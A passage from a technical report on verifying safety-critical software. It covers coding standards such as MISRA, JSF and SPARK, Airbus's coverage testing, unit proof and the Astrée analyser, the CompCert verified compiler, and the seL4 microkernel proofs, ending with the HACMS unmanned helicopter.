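Tools cannot check all of these rules. Perforce's *Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) C++ Coding Standards 2005*, a datasheet for the 2024 version of an analysis tool, counts 233 rules, 29 of which static analysis cannot check. The tool enforces 139 of the other 204. Users have to read the code or use other means to check the 94 rules that the tool does not enforce.

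Both the JPL and F-35 standards draw on MISRA C. A group of British car companies published its first edition in 1998, and other industries soon adopted it. The 2004 edition has 141 rules. It overlaps with the Power of Ten on recursion and memory allocation, but covers far more of the ways C can behave unexpectedly. MISRA holds the copyright, so JPL had to leave the text of those rules out of the public version of its standard.

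### SPARK: contracts and proof on the C-130J

A short line of C can have more than one meaning. Praxis HIS's *SPARK Language and Toolset an intensive overview* (2006) gives an example that sets a variable to 9 if the computer evaluates the line from left to right. In the other order, the program overruns an area of memory, and the rules of C then allow any result. One compiler produced 4,198,647 and another 4,198,748. No analysis tool could give the right answer, because C doesn't define one.

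SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language that the US Defense Department commissioned. SPARK is designed so that every program has exactly one meaning. A function may return a value but may not change any variable as a side effect, so the order in which the computer evaluates an expression cannot affect the result. SPARK also forbids aliasing, in which two names refer to the same variable. Suppose a routine sets X to 0 and then sets Y to 1. If the caller supplies the same variable for both names, X may end up as 1, when a reader would expect 0. SPARK's checking tool, the Examiner, rejects such a call.

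Praxis Critical Systems' *Correctness by Construction of High Integrity Software* (2003) lists bounded memory and time among SPARK's design goals. To reach these goals, the designers removed Ada's parallel tasks and generics (code templates) and restricted some control structures. SPARK later allowed parallel tasks in a limited form called the Ravenscar Profile, which fixes the set of tasks in advance so that a tool can check whether each will meet its deadlines.

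The designers also added a language for contracts, which state what a routine needs and what it delivers. Reviewers and tools can check any routine using only the contracts of the routines it calls, so they can start before the rest of the program is written.

Lockheed used SPARK for the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft because Britain's Ministry of Defence, which chose the aircraft partway through the design, asked for extensive static analysis. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the tools, includes a paper written jointly with Lockheed. The software for the mission computers and their backups had about 200,000 lines. Lockheed's engineers were already writing requirements as tables, with input ranges and an output formula in each row, and they could copy a row into a SPARK contract almost word for word.

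Here is a small routine with a contract in the notation of that time. An Ada compiler ignores the lines that begin with `--#`, but the Examiner reads them.

```ada
procedure Add_Fuel (Total : in out Integer; Amount : in Integer)
--# derives Total from Total, Amount;
--# pre  Total >= 0 and Total <= 30000 and
--#      Amount >= 0 and Amount <= 2000;
--# post Total = Total~ + Amount;
is
begin
   Total := Total + Amount;
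end Add_Fuel;
```

The `derives` line lists the values the result may depend on. The Examiner compares it with the code and reports any difference. In the same pass, it finds variables that the program might read before giving them a value, a mistake that testers can miss for a long time if it happens on only one branch. On the C-130J, engineers found one coding error within minutes of converting the code to SPARK, after a week of testing had failed to find it.

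The precondition, `pre`, is what the caller must ensure before the call. The postcondition, `post`, is what must then be true when the routine finishes, and `Total~` is the value of `Total` at the start. The Examiner generates proof obligations from the code and the contract. These are statements that someone must prove to show that the code is correct.

One of them concerns overflow. If the computer stores integers in 16 bits, they run from −32,768 to 32,767, and a larger sum does not fit. The routine performs one addition, so the obligation is that for all whole numbers T and A,

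if 0 ≤ T ≤ 30,000 and 0 ≤ A ≤ 2,000, then −32,768 ≤ T + A ≤ 32,767.

Adding the two assumptions gives 0 ≤ T + A ≤ 32,000. Both bounds are within the limits, so the addition cannot overflow. This one line of algebra covers about 60 million pairs of inputs. Without the precondition, the obligation would be false, because T = 32,767 and A = 1 give 32,768. It would also be false if the contract allowed amounts up to 3,000, since the sum could then reach 33,000.

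Wherever another routine calls `Add_Fuel`, the Examiner generates a further obligation to show that both values are within the limits. If an amount comes from a sensor, the calling routine has to check it before the call. Programmers can also put such limits in the declaration of a variable. In an interview with Electronic Design, Brosgol gives the example of a variable restricted to values from 0 to 100, a range that helps an analyser work out tighter limits for later calculations.

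The postcondition is even simpler to prove, because the code assigns exactly the sum that the contract specifies. Neither proof shows that the sensor is accurate or that the aircraft's fuel limit is 32,000.

A second tool, the Simplifier, proves many obligations automatically, and engineers prove the rest with an interactive program. It is unclear how much of this proof work Lockheed did. The joint paper presents proof as a normal step in Lockheed's process, but Praxis Critical Systems reports elsewhere in the brochure that Lockheed did not originally do it. AeroSystems International, a British contractor, used proof in a later review and found it cheaper than the other kinds of static analysis in that review.

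### Fault rates by language

The best-known evidence on language subsets comes from that later review, in which AeroSystems International examined the C-130J's software after the aircraft was certified. In 2003 Andy German of QinetiQ, which advised the Ministry of Defence on certification, published rates for military aircraft software that reviewers had analysed in this way. Amey (2004), who worked for SPARK's maker, links these rates to the C-130J, whose code came from many suppliers and had already passed at level A or B.

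| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines, average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 | 12.5 (generated code) |
| Pascal | 50 | 167 | 50 |
| PLM | 20 | – | – |
| Ada | 25 | 50 | 4.8 (generated code) |
| Lucol | 12.5 | – | – |
| SPARK | 4 | – | – |

An anomaly is anything the analysis found wrong. The worst C program had one anomaly for every two lines, but only about 1% of all anomalies had safety implications.

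Praxis Critical Systems describes the result as a tenfold improvement from C to Ada and another tenfold improvement from Ada to SPARK. German's averages show smaller differences. SPARK code had about a sixth as many anomalies as Ada code, and Ada code had between a seventh as many as C code and almost the same number. Automatically generated Ada code had almost as few anomalies as SPARK code.

The figures cannot isolate the effect of the language, because different suppliers wrote different systems and a team that chose SPARK was probably more careful in other ways. Lockheed's SPARK code also had unusually precise requirements. The measurement favours SPARK too, because reviewers counted the problems that static analysis could find, and Lockheed had already run static analysis on its SPARK code and fixed the problems it found. The table is decent evidence that SPARK and its tools together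 leave fewer such problems, but weak evidence about the subset alone.

German also saw no real difference between code certified to level A and code certified to level B, although level A requires much more thorough testing. The review found serious errors even in level A software. Static analysis and independent reading of the code evidently catch problems that the extra tests miss, and independent reading found about 60% of all the anomalies. German put the average cost of a full retrospective analysis at under $13 million per type of aircraft, less than 0.4% of the cost of development.

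### When following a rule makes the code worse

In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, Boogerd and Moonen (2008) tested individual MISRA rules on 214 successive versions of a driver for a mobile television receiver, about 91,000 lines of C from the chip maker NXP. The developers had not followed any coding standard, so the code still contained the violations that a standard would have removed. If the rules point to real problems, versions with more violations per line should have more known faults per line.

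In the first phase, when the developers were mainly adding features, no rule had a significant relation. In the later phase, when they were mainly fixing bugs, many rules did, but the relation was negative for a few. The code violated only 72 of the 141 rules, so the experiment could not test the others.

Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, next studied a larger television component, checking whether lines that broke a rule were later changed to fix a fault. They compared each rule with random selection. If 10% of all lines were faulty and a rule flagged 200 lines, random selection would find about 20 faulty ones, and the rule would have to find clearly more. Ten rules performed clearly better than chance. Across releases, the overall density of violations had no relation to the density of faults. About 30% of lines contained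 a violation, and a single rule accounted for 83% of all violations.

Noise on this scale can do harm because any change to a program may introduce a new fault, a point Boogerd and Moonen cite from earlier work by Adams. Programmers who rewrite thousands of harmless lines to satisfy a rule may add more faults than they remove. Les Hatton, a critic of MISRA C 2004, warned that "compliance may make matters worse not better".

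This objection applies most to old code, because a programmer who follows the rules from the start has no working lines to rewrite. JPL expects its first four levels to have no measurable effect on the cost of new code, while older projects must weigh the effort against the risk. But JPL also makes programmers rewrite correct code if an analyser wrongly flags it, which is the kind of change that worried Adams. JPL's reason is that many developers have dismissed a warning and later found that it was right. A high share of the reports on Curiosity led to changes, which suggests that the tools did not raise many false alarms, although a change does not prove that there was a fault.

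The other reply is that the rules were meant to do more than prevent faults. Boogerd and Moonen tested only fault prevention, and they acknowledge that standards have other goals. A program could contain ten recursive routines that all work, and a study of its faults would find the ban on recursion useless. But without the ban or some substitute, nobody could calculate how much stack the program needs. The F-35 rules ban exceptions solely because of what tools can analyse.

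That defence applies only to rules that make a particular analysis possible, and only if someone carries out the analysis. It does not cover the F-35's naming conventions, which Lockheed Martin does not even require anyone to verify. For such rules, the evidence from NXP is a good reason to keep the list short, as Holzmann did.

### Rust

The compiler for Rust, a newer language, enforces some of these restrictions. At any moment, a Rust program may have either one reference that allows it to change a value or any number that allow it only to read that value. This prevents much of the aliasing that SPARK forbids, except in sections that the programmer marks as `unsafe`. SPARK's designers have since borrowed the idea and now allow pointers under similar ownership rules.

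Rust does not replace a coding standard. Its compiler accepts recursion, unbounded loops and memory allocation at any time, so a reviewer who needs limits on stack, time and memory still has to add the old rules against them. An industry group, the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium, began work on coding guidelines in 2024. In March 2025 the Rust project adopted a written specification of the language from Ferrous Systems, a company that sells a Rust compiler for safety-critical work. MISRA published a new edition of its C rules the same year, with an addendum on which of them apply to Rust.

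## Airbus flight controls: coverage tests, static analysis and a proved compiler

Airbus runs the kinds of analysis that a restricted language makes possible, and certification authorities have accepted some of its proofs in place of tests. Its most critical flight control software must meet level A of DO-178C. Developers normally meet that level mainly by testing. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, puts verification at about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software.

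### Traceability in both directions

In addition to the two-way links between requirements and code, developers must trace test cases to both the requirements they check and the code they exercise, according to Rapita Systems.

According to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Airbus writes low-level requirements for small design units, each of which becomes one function in C. A reviewer checking a function therefore has one set of requirements to compare it with. In Airbus's newer process, designers also use keywords to link parts of the design to high-level requirements, and a tool reports any part without a link.

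The tool cannot check whether a link is right. The designer might link a function to a fuel limit when the function checks something else, and someone would have to read, test or prove the function to find out.

### Four tests for the consent routine

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from the requirements, not the code, and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain that a gap in coverage can mean a missing test, an inadequate requirement or code that serves no requirement. If testers wrote tests from the code instead, they could reach full coverage without noticing that some of the code served no requirement.

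Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). In the consent routine from the start of this report, `A && B && !F` is a decision, and A, B and F are its conditions. According to Rapita Systems, tests must use every entry and exit point in the program, and must make every decision and condition both true and false. Each condition must also independently affect its decision, which testers can show by changing only that condition and getting a different result.

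Four tests are enough for the consent routine, with 1 for "set" and 0 for "not set":

| A | B | F | Result | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | permit | The starting point |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | Changing A alone changes the result |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | Changing B alone changes the result |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | refuse | Changing F alone changes the result |

Exhaustive testing takes eight tests. The number of tests that MC/DC saves grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision that joins *n* separate conditions with "and" needs *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2^*n* for every combination. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

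Weaker measures can miss simple mistakes. Suppose the programmer types "or" instead of "and", giving `(A || B) && !F`. The tests 110 and 001 run every statement and give every condition both values, and the faulty routine returns the right result for both. But they don't show that A can change the result by itself. In this code it can do so only when B is not set, so the tester has to add 100. The routine then permits the command with only one consent, and the test fails.

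MC/DC would also catch the sabotaged routine that statement coverage missed in the section on nuclear weapon software. It requires the comparison `ticks == 86400` to be true at least once, which would not happen in an hour-long test.

Coverage cannot reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. If the routine checks only `A && B`, three tests give full MC/DC without exposing the missing fault flag. Only a test based on the requirement would find it. Coverage is also weak at checking behaviour that comes from arithmetic rather than conditions, which is one reason it shows so little about neural networks.

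### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in late 2011, lets developers replace some tests with formal methods. It defines a formal method as a model with an exact mathematical meaning, combined with an analysis of that model. The analysis can be a deductive proof, model checking or abstract interpretation.

A proof covers all inputs, so there are no test cases whose coverage anyone could measure. Moy and Ledinot describe four checks that take the place of structural coverage:

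| Check | What the developer must show | In the consent routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption in the proof is justified | Each input is always either set or not set |
| Complete | The requirements give an output for every possible input | All eight rows have a required result |
| Dataflow | Outputs depend only on the intended inputs | The result depends on A, B and F and not on a counter |
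| Extraneous code | All code serves a requirement | The routine has no branch that can never run |

In the completeness check, a tool can find inputs that no requirement covers. Suppose the requirements are "permit if A and B are set and F is not" and "refuse if A or B is not set". The first covers one of the eight combinations and the second covers six, so neither covers the case where all three are set. But if the engineers had overlooked a second fault signal, the requirements could cover every combination of A, B and F and still be unsafe.

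People have to search for extraneous code because a practical tool would miss some of it, a consequence of the limits that Rice's theorem places on general program checkers. DO-333 therefore calls for "review or analysis (other than formal)". At Airbus, a reviewer reads the source code to find parts that can never run.

Airbus has used proof in place of some tests since 2002, well before DO-333. It calls the method "unit proof" because the proofs replace unit tests, which check one function at a time. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of a function as preconditions and postconditions, much like the contracts in SPARK. After a programmer writes the function in C, a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the code meets these conditions. The standard at that time, DO-178B, did not provide for this, so Airbus had to get the authorities to accept it as an alternative way to comply.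 Airbus used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, largely because it made maintenance easier. In a later version of the process, engineers can choose whether to prove or test each function. Brahmi and colleagues found that proof could cover about 90% of the code in a small but realistic example. About 90% of those proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied the loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass of a loop. The company wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% but had not reached that goal. It expected to save 50% on two projects, but did not yet have firm measurements to support that figure.

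The developer also has to check the proof tool. Under DO-178B, Caveat counted as a verification tool, which can miss an error but cannot put one into the aircraft's software. To qualify such a tool, the developer runs it on a representative set of cases and confirms that it gives the expected results, so trust in these proofs rests partly on ordinary testing.

### How Astrée follows every run at once

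If a C program divides by zero or reads past the end of an array, the C standard no longer defines what happens next, so a proof about the program's result may not hold. Airbus uses an analyser called Astrée to show that such run-time errors cannot occur anywhere in a program. The École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001, according to the university's account, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*.

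Astrée relies on abstract interpretation, which means working through a program with sets of possible values instead of single values. Take a loop that smooths a sensor reading:

```c
x = 0;
while (1) {
    u = read_sensor();   /* always between -1 and 1 */
    x = 0.5 * x + u;
}
```

A test would follow one sequence of sensor readings, whereas an analyser can keep an interval that contains every value x could have. At the start, x is 0. After one pass it lies between −1 and 1, after two between −1.5 and 1.5, and after three between −1.75 and 1.75. The interval keeps growing by ever smaller amounts, so an analyser that only followed the loop pass by pass would never finish.

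The analyser can instead pick an interval and check it. Suppose x is between −2 and 2 before a pass. Then 0.5x is between −1 and 1, and adding u gives a value between −2 and 2 again. Because x starts at 0, which is inside the interval, it stays inside for every sequence of readings, however long the loop runs. "x is between −2 and 2" is therefore an invariant.

The same reasoning shows which guesses work. An interval from −M to M holds if

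0.5M + 1 ≤ M,

which is true whenever M is at least 2. A guess of 1.9 fails, because the next value could be 1.95. A guess of 10 works but is loose. If the analyser puts it through the loop once, the interval shrinks to between −6 and 6, and then to between −4 and 4. Astrée uses both steps, called widening and narrowing: it jumps to an interval that is large enough and then tightens it.

The invariant can rule out errors elsewhere. If a later line divides by x − 3, the divisor is always between −5 and −1, so the program cannot divide by zero there.

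This method is sound, meaning that it never misses an error of the kinds it covers, because the sets contain every value that can occur. They may also contain values that can't, and these cause false alarms. École Normale Supérieure gives the example of a program that stores the answer to "is X zero?" in a variable B, and later divides by X only if B is false. An analyser that tracked the two variables separately would warn about a division by zero. Astrée tracks how B and X are related, so it gives no warning.

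Flight control programs contain many digital filters, which are harder to analyse. In another of the university's examples, each new output is 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus some terms that depend on the input. If an analyser tracks only the range of the earlier outputs, and both lie between −M and M, it must allow for a new output as large as 1.5M + 0.7M = 2.2M, even before adding the input. This bound more than doubles on every pass, so the analyser cannot find a fixed interval that contains the output. But the outputs do stay bounded, because successive outputs cannot keep taking the worst combination of values. Astrée's method for filters shows that the output in this example stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

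Rounding makes the problem harder still, because a computer stores decimal numbers with limited precision. A short example program from École Normale Supérieure adds 1 to a large number, subtracts 1 from the same number and takes the difference between the two results. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. Astrée's bounds have to allow for such errors.

### Results on the A340 and A380

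In November 2003, Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight control software, a program of 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a 2.8 GHz desktop computer, used 300 megabytes of memory and produced no false alarms.

Astrée's developers began adapting it to the A380's flight control software in January 2004. Airbus was using it by the end of that year, a few months before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. Cousot (2007), one of Astrée's designers, put the A380's primary flight control software at a million lines. École Normale Supérieure gives no running time or false alarm count for that software. Souyris and colleagues report that Astrée can handle 500,000 lines of this kind of code in an acceptable time with almost no false alarms, but they do not name the aircraft.

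The usefulness of such a tool depends largely on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a program has 100,000 operations that could go wrong, and the analyser wrongly flags 1% of them. Engineers then have to investigate 1,000 false alarms by hand, because they cannot tell in advance which warnings are real. École Normale Supérieure puts the typical false-alarm rate for general-purpose analysers at 10% to 20%.

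Astrée achieves its low rate by being specialised. Its developers built it for control programs that repeat the same cycle of work, many of which Airbus generates automatically from diagrams. Delmas and Souyris, who work at Airbus, write that users must also be able to tune it to a particular program. The A340 result, though strong evidence about that program, is therefore only weak evidence of how Astrée would do on arbitrary C code. The coding rules also help, because the Power of Ten forbids recursion and dynamic memory allocation in flight, and Astrée handles neither.

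Other developers have combined abstract interpretation with deductive proof. Moy and Ledinot describe an experiment at Dassault-Aviation on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. The engineers had a few hundred conditions that should hold even with abnormal inputs. They proved about 85% of these by abstract interpretation and used deductive proof for the rest.

### The compiler as a weak point

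Unit proof and Astrée both analyze the C source code. Traditional tests run the object code, so they can catch compiler errors as well as programming errors. A developer who replaces those tests with proofs about the source code loses that check on the compiler and needs another reason to trust it.

Airbus traditionally compiled its flight control software without optimisation, which rewrites a program to make it smaller or faster. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* explains that compiling without optimisation produces predictable patterns of instructions. Engineers can then match the object code with the source code, as level A normally requires, but the program is less efficient.

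In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested how far people can trust ordinary compilers. They used Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the others, that compiler was probably at fault.

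Over three years, researchers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others incorrectly, including several compilers routinely used for safety-critical systems. One version of the widely used compiler GCC mistranslated a function that compared 1 with 255, so the resulting program evaluated 1 as larger. Even with optimisation turned off, Csmith found two bugs that produced wrong code in GCC and nine in LLVM, another widely used compiler.

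CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of its translation. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), the guarantee is that if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Errors such as out-of-range array accesses cause undefined behaviour.

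CompCert's guarantee applies only to programs with no undefined behavior, and Astrée can show that a program has none. If unit proof then shows that a function meets its low-level requirements, CompCert's proof extends that result to the assembly code.

People must trust some parts of the compiler because the proof does not cover them. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists several, including the first stage, which simplifies ordinary C before the proved stages begin, and the code that expands certain shorthand instructions at the end. People must also trust the mathematical definition of C used in the proof, and the software that turns the proved compiler into an executable program. CompCert's developers have since extended the proof to more of the compiler, but errors still occur in the trusted parts. In one recent bug, CompCert wrote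 out the parts of a rarely used instruction in the wrong order.

Csmith's results match this division. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the unproved first stage. For example, CompCert mishandled a comparison between −1 and a value that could only be 0 or 1. They found two more bugs where an incomplete definition of the processor's instructions let CompCert request more memory than one instruction had room to specify, although the next tool in the chain rejected the code. They found no errors in the proved optimisation stages, where every other compiler they tested had bugs. By early 2011, after corrections, about six years of processor time had turned up no further case of wrong code in the development version.

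This is strong evidence for the proof, but Csmith did not at the time generate programs with floating-point numbers (the computer's form of decimal numbers), which flight control software uses constantly. The CompCert project added a full proof of its floating-point arithmetic in July 2012.

Airbus had already tried CompCert on level A flight control software, and was introducing it on live projects by the time Brahmi and colleagues wrote their account. Much later, AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced that the compiler had been qualified for a computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, calls this the first time that critical avionics software could earn certification credit under DO-178C from the choice of compiler. Developers can now use proofs about the source code to replace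 some of the tests they would otherwise have to run on the object code.

CompCert had previously qualified for use in nuclear industry software. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant system whose developers use only the CompCert features that the proof covers.

### Errors in the requirements

None of these tools can show that the requirements are right. Suppose an engineer wrote 0.5 in the requirements for the smoothing loop when the correct number was 0.9. Unit proof would show that the code computes 0.5x + u, as required. Astrée would show that x stays between −2 and 2, and CompCert would translate the program faithfully. Every check would succeed, but the aircraft would respond incorrectly to its sensors.

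Completeness checks help only with inputs the engineers have listed. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement. Airbus wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so no tool could prove that the code met them. Engineers instead tested the assembled software against those requirements.

Souyris and colleagues point out that Airbus develops much of the flight control hardware from scratch for each new aircraft, so software tests on the real hardware also expose faults in the computer. They expected Airbus to keep more tests than the software alone would need, because a proof about the program would not find those faults.

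Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. This claim does not cover accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong.

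## The seL4 kernel on an unmanned helicopter: a small trusted core with a proof

Airbus can analyse its flight control software from end to end because it writes all of it under strict rules. Many other systems also have to run code that nobody wrote for review, such as Linux or a camera driver. Designers can still make a safety or security claim about such a system reviewable if the claim depends on only a small part of the software, called the trusted computing base. The rest can fail, or even be malicious, without making the claim false.

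### From the reference monitor to partitions

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A 1972 study by James Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or a device. Programs must not be able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because nobody could establish that a huge monitor met the first two requirements.

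Designers usually put these checks in the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges. In 1981 Rushby proposed the separation kernel, which makes one computer behave like several, connected only by the channels the designer has listed. Reviewers can check the separation once and then examine each program without worrying about what the others might do to it.

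Aircraft makers apply a similar idea through ARINC 653, a standard from the 1990s for computers that several programs share. Each program runs in a partition with its own memory and fixed slots in a repeating schedule. Suppose the schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds and gives 50 to navigation, 30 to a display and 20 to a maintenance log. If the log program gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own 20 milliseconds, and the other two still run on time. The developer can therefore certify the log program to a lower assurance level than navigation. The kernel that enforces the partitions has to meet the highest level of any program it protects.

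### Ten thousand lines against tens of millions

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves as much work as possible to ordinary programs without special privileges. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and that of mainstream operating systems at tens of millions. Heiser, one of seL4's designers, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. By that rule, a system of 20 million lines has 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. A kernel of 10,000 lines would still have 10 to 30, so small size alone is not enough.

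Small size does make a proof affordable. Heiser reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Splitting a specification of size *n* into *k* equal modules could at best reduce the effort from *n*² to

*k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*.

The parts of a microkernel depend on each other too closely to save much work this way, so its designers have a strong reason to leave features out.

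seL4 has no file system or network code, and its only device driver is for a timer. It mainly runs programs, keeps their memory apart and passes messages between them. A program can use something only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to an object with the rights to use it. If a program's only capability lets it send messages on one channel, it can't read another program's memory.

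### Three descriptions of one kernel

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The paper describes the kernel at three levels of detail in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step.

The abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team translated it automatically from a prototype they wrote in Haskell, a language close to mathematics. Programmers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast.

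| Description | Original source | Size in Isabelle | Proof linking it to the description above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | written in Isabelle | 4,900 lines | – |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 lines | 110,000 lines |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | 15,000 lines | 55,000 lines |

The levels differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which decides what runs next. A thread is a sequence of instructions that the kernel can run or pause. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification searches queues in priority order, and the C code implements that search with arrays and pointers.

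Refinement is the relation that the team proved between the levels. Let *R* be a relation that holds when a detailed state *s* and an abstract state *σ* describe the same situation. The proof must show that

if *R*(*s*, *σ*) holds and the detailed version can move from *s* to *s′*, then the abstract version can move from *σ* to some *σ′* for which *R*(*s′*, *σ′*) holds.

If the two versions start in matching states, they still match after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

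In a simplified scheduler, threads A, B and C are ready and D is waiting for a message. The abstract state is the set {A, B, C}. In the detailed state, B is in the high-priority queue, and A and C are in the low-priority queue. The detailed version picks B, and the abstract version has a matching step because it may pick any of the three. If a bug made the detailed version run D, no abstract step would match and the proof would fail.

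The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The proof allows for any behaviour by the programs running on the kernel, including deliberate attacks. It also shows that the kernel cannot crash or loop forever if the proof's assumptions hold.

Reviewers can therefore study the abstract specification, which is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, but they learn only which behaviors it rules out. For example, a scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract rule above, even though the computer would do no useful work. A reviewer who needs to know that urgent threads run first has to read the executable specification.

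### What the proof cost

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype, and the proof took about 20. Klein and colleagues attribute 9 of those 20 to tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 to seL4 itself. They estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years including its proof, twice the estimate from a standard formula for writing seL4 with no special assurance. People did this work long before AI systems could write such proofs.

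Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but a large share could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one place, the code checked a hardware signal against the wrong "nothing to report" value, although the rest of the kernel used the right one. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the earlier proof relating the two specifications had already exposed those.

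Later changes to the kernel can require a lot of new proof work. One simple new operation took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to prove, because it broke assumptions that much of the existing proof relied on. These assumptions are invariants of the whole kernel, such as "every link in this list has a matching link back". If one routine changes a list, the team has to show that no other routine can damage it. Work on invariants took 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof.

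### Design concessions

The designers simplified the kernel to keep the proof manageable. An interrupt is a hardware signal that makes the processor stop its current work to handle an event. If interrupts could arrive anywhere in the kernel, the proof would have to cover one between every two steps. seL4 therefore runs with interrupts mostly turned off and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. Almost all its operations are short enough to finish without a check. Deleting an object can take a long time, so the kernel records its progress and can stop partway to handle an interrupt. The 2009 proof also covered only one processor core, since code running on several cores at once is much harder to reason about.

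The team wrote the kernel in a subset of C that excludes `goto` and calls through function pointers, both of which the Power of Ten also forbids. The subset does not allow taking the address of a local variable, so programmers sometimes used global variables instead. The Air Force bans global variables in nuclear weapon software, but the ban matters less in seL4 because the machine-checked proof covers every line that might change one.

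These restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-tuned assembly code in a similar kernel. In 2009 the proof did not yet cover this fast message-sending code, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a proof of it in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. When a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s, the simplifications it needed made that kernel about ten times slower.

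### From correct C to security proofs

A kernel can match its specification and still let one program spy on another, if the specification allows it. The seL4 team therefore also proved security properties. Integrity means that a program cannot change data unless the access rules allow it, and confidentiality means that a program cannot learn about another program without permission.

Refinement alone does not guarantee confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1. The code could return the value of a secret bit, which would satisfy the specification but leak the secret. The confidentiality proof therefore has to compare what a program can observe when another program's secrets differ.

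The seL4 team also removed the need to trust the compiler. They compile the kernel with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and then use a separate tool to prove that the resulting object code matches the C code. CompCert's developers instead proved the compiler itself correct, once, for every program it accepts. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the seL4 approach works when GCC optimises the code moderately. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the first such proof for a 64-bit processor.

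Which proofs cover seL4 depends on the processor and the kernel's configuration. The table below shows the best proof coverage for each type of processor. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* with a more recent update from Proofcraft (2026), which seL4's proof engineers founded.

| Processor type | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Object code matches C |
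|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes, since August 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | yes, without the fast message route | no | no | no |

A product may have fewer proofs than its row suggests. The 32-bit Arm version that supports virtual machines, which let a whole operating system run as one program, has only the first of the four proofs. The 64-bit Arm version supports virtual machines too, so its new confidentiality proof matters for systems that run Linux alongside critical software. In June 2026, Proofcraft also finished the correctness proof of a RISC-V version that can limit how much processor time each program uses. Versions that run on several processor cores at once still have no complete proof.

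### The Little Bird

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 it became a test vehicle for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Professional security testers attacked the original aircraft and gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they chose. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's makers, Boeing had designed that version for safety but not for security.

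The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. The mission software was originally one large application on Linux, so an attacker who took over any part of it could reach the rest.

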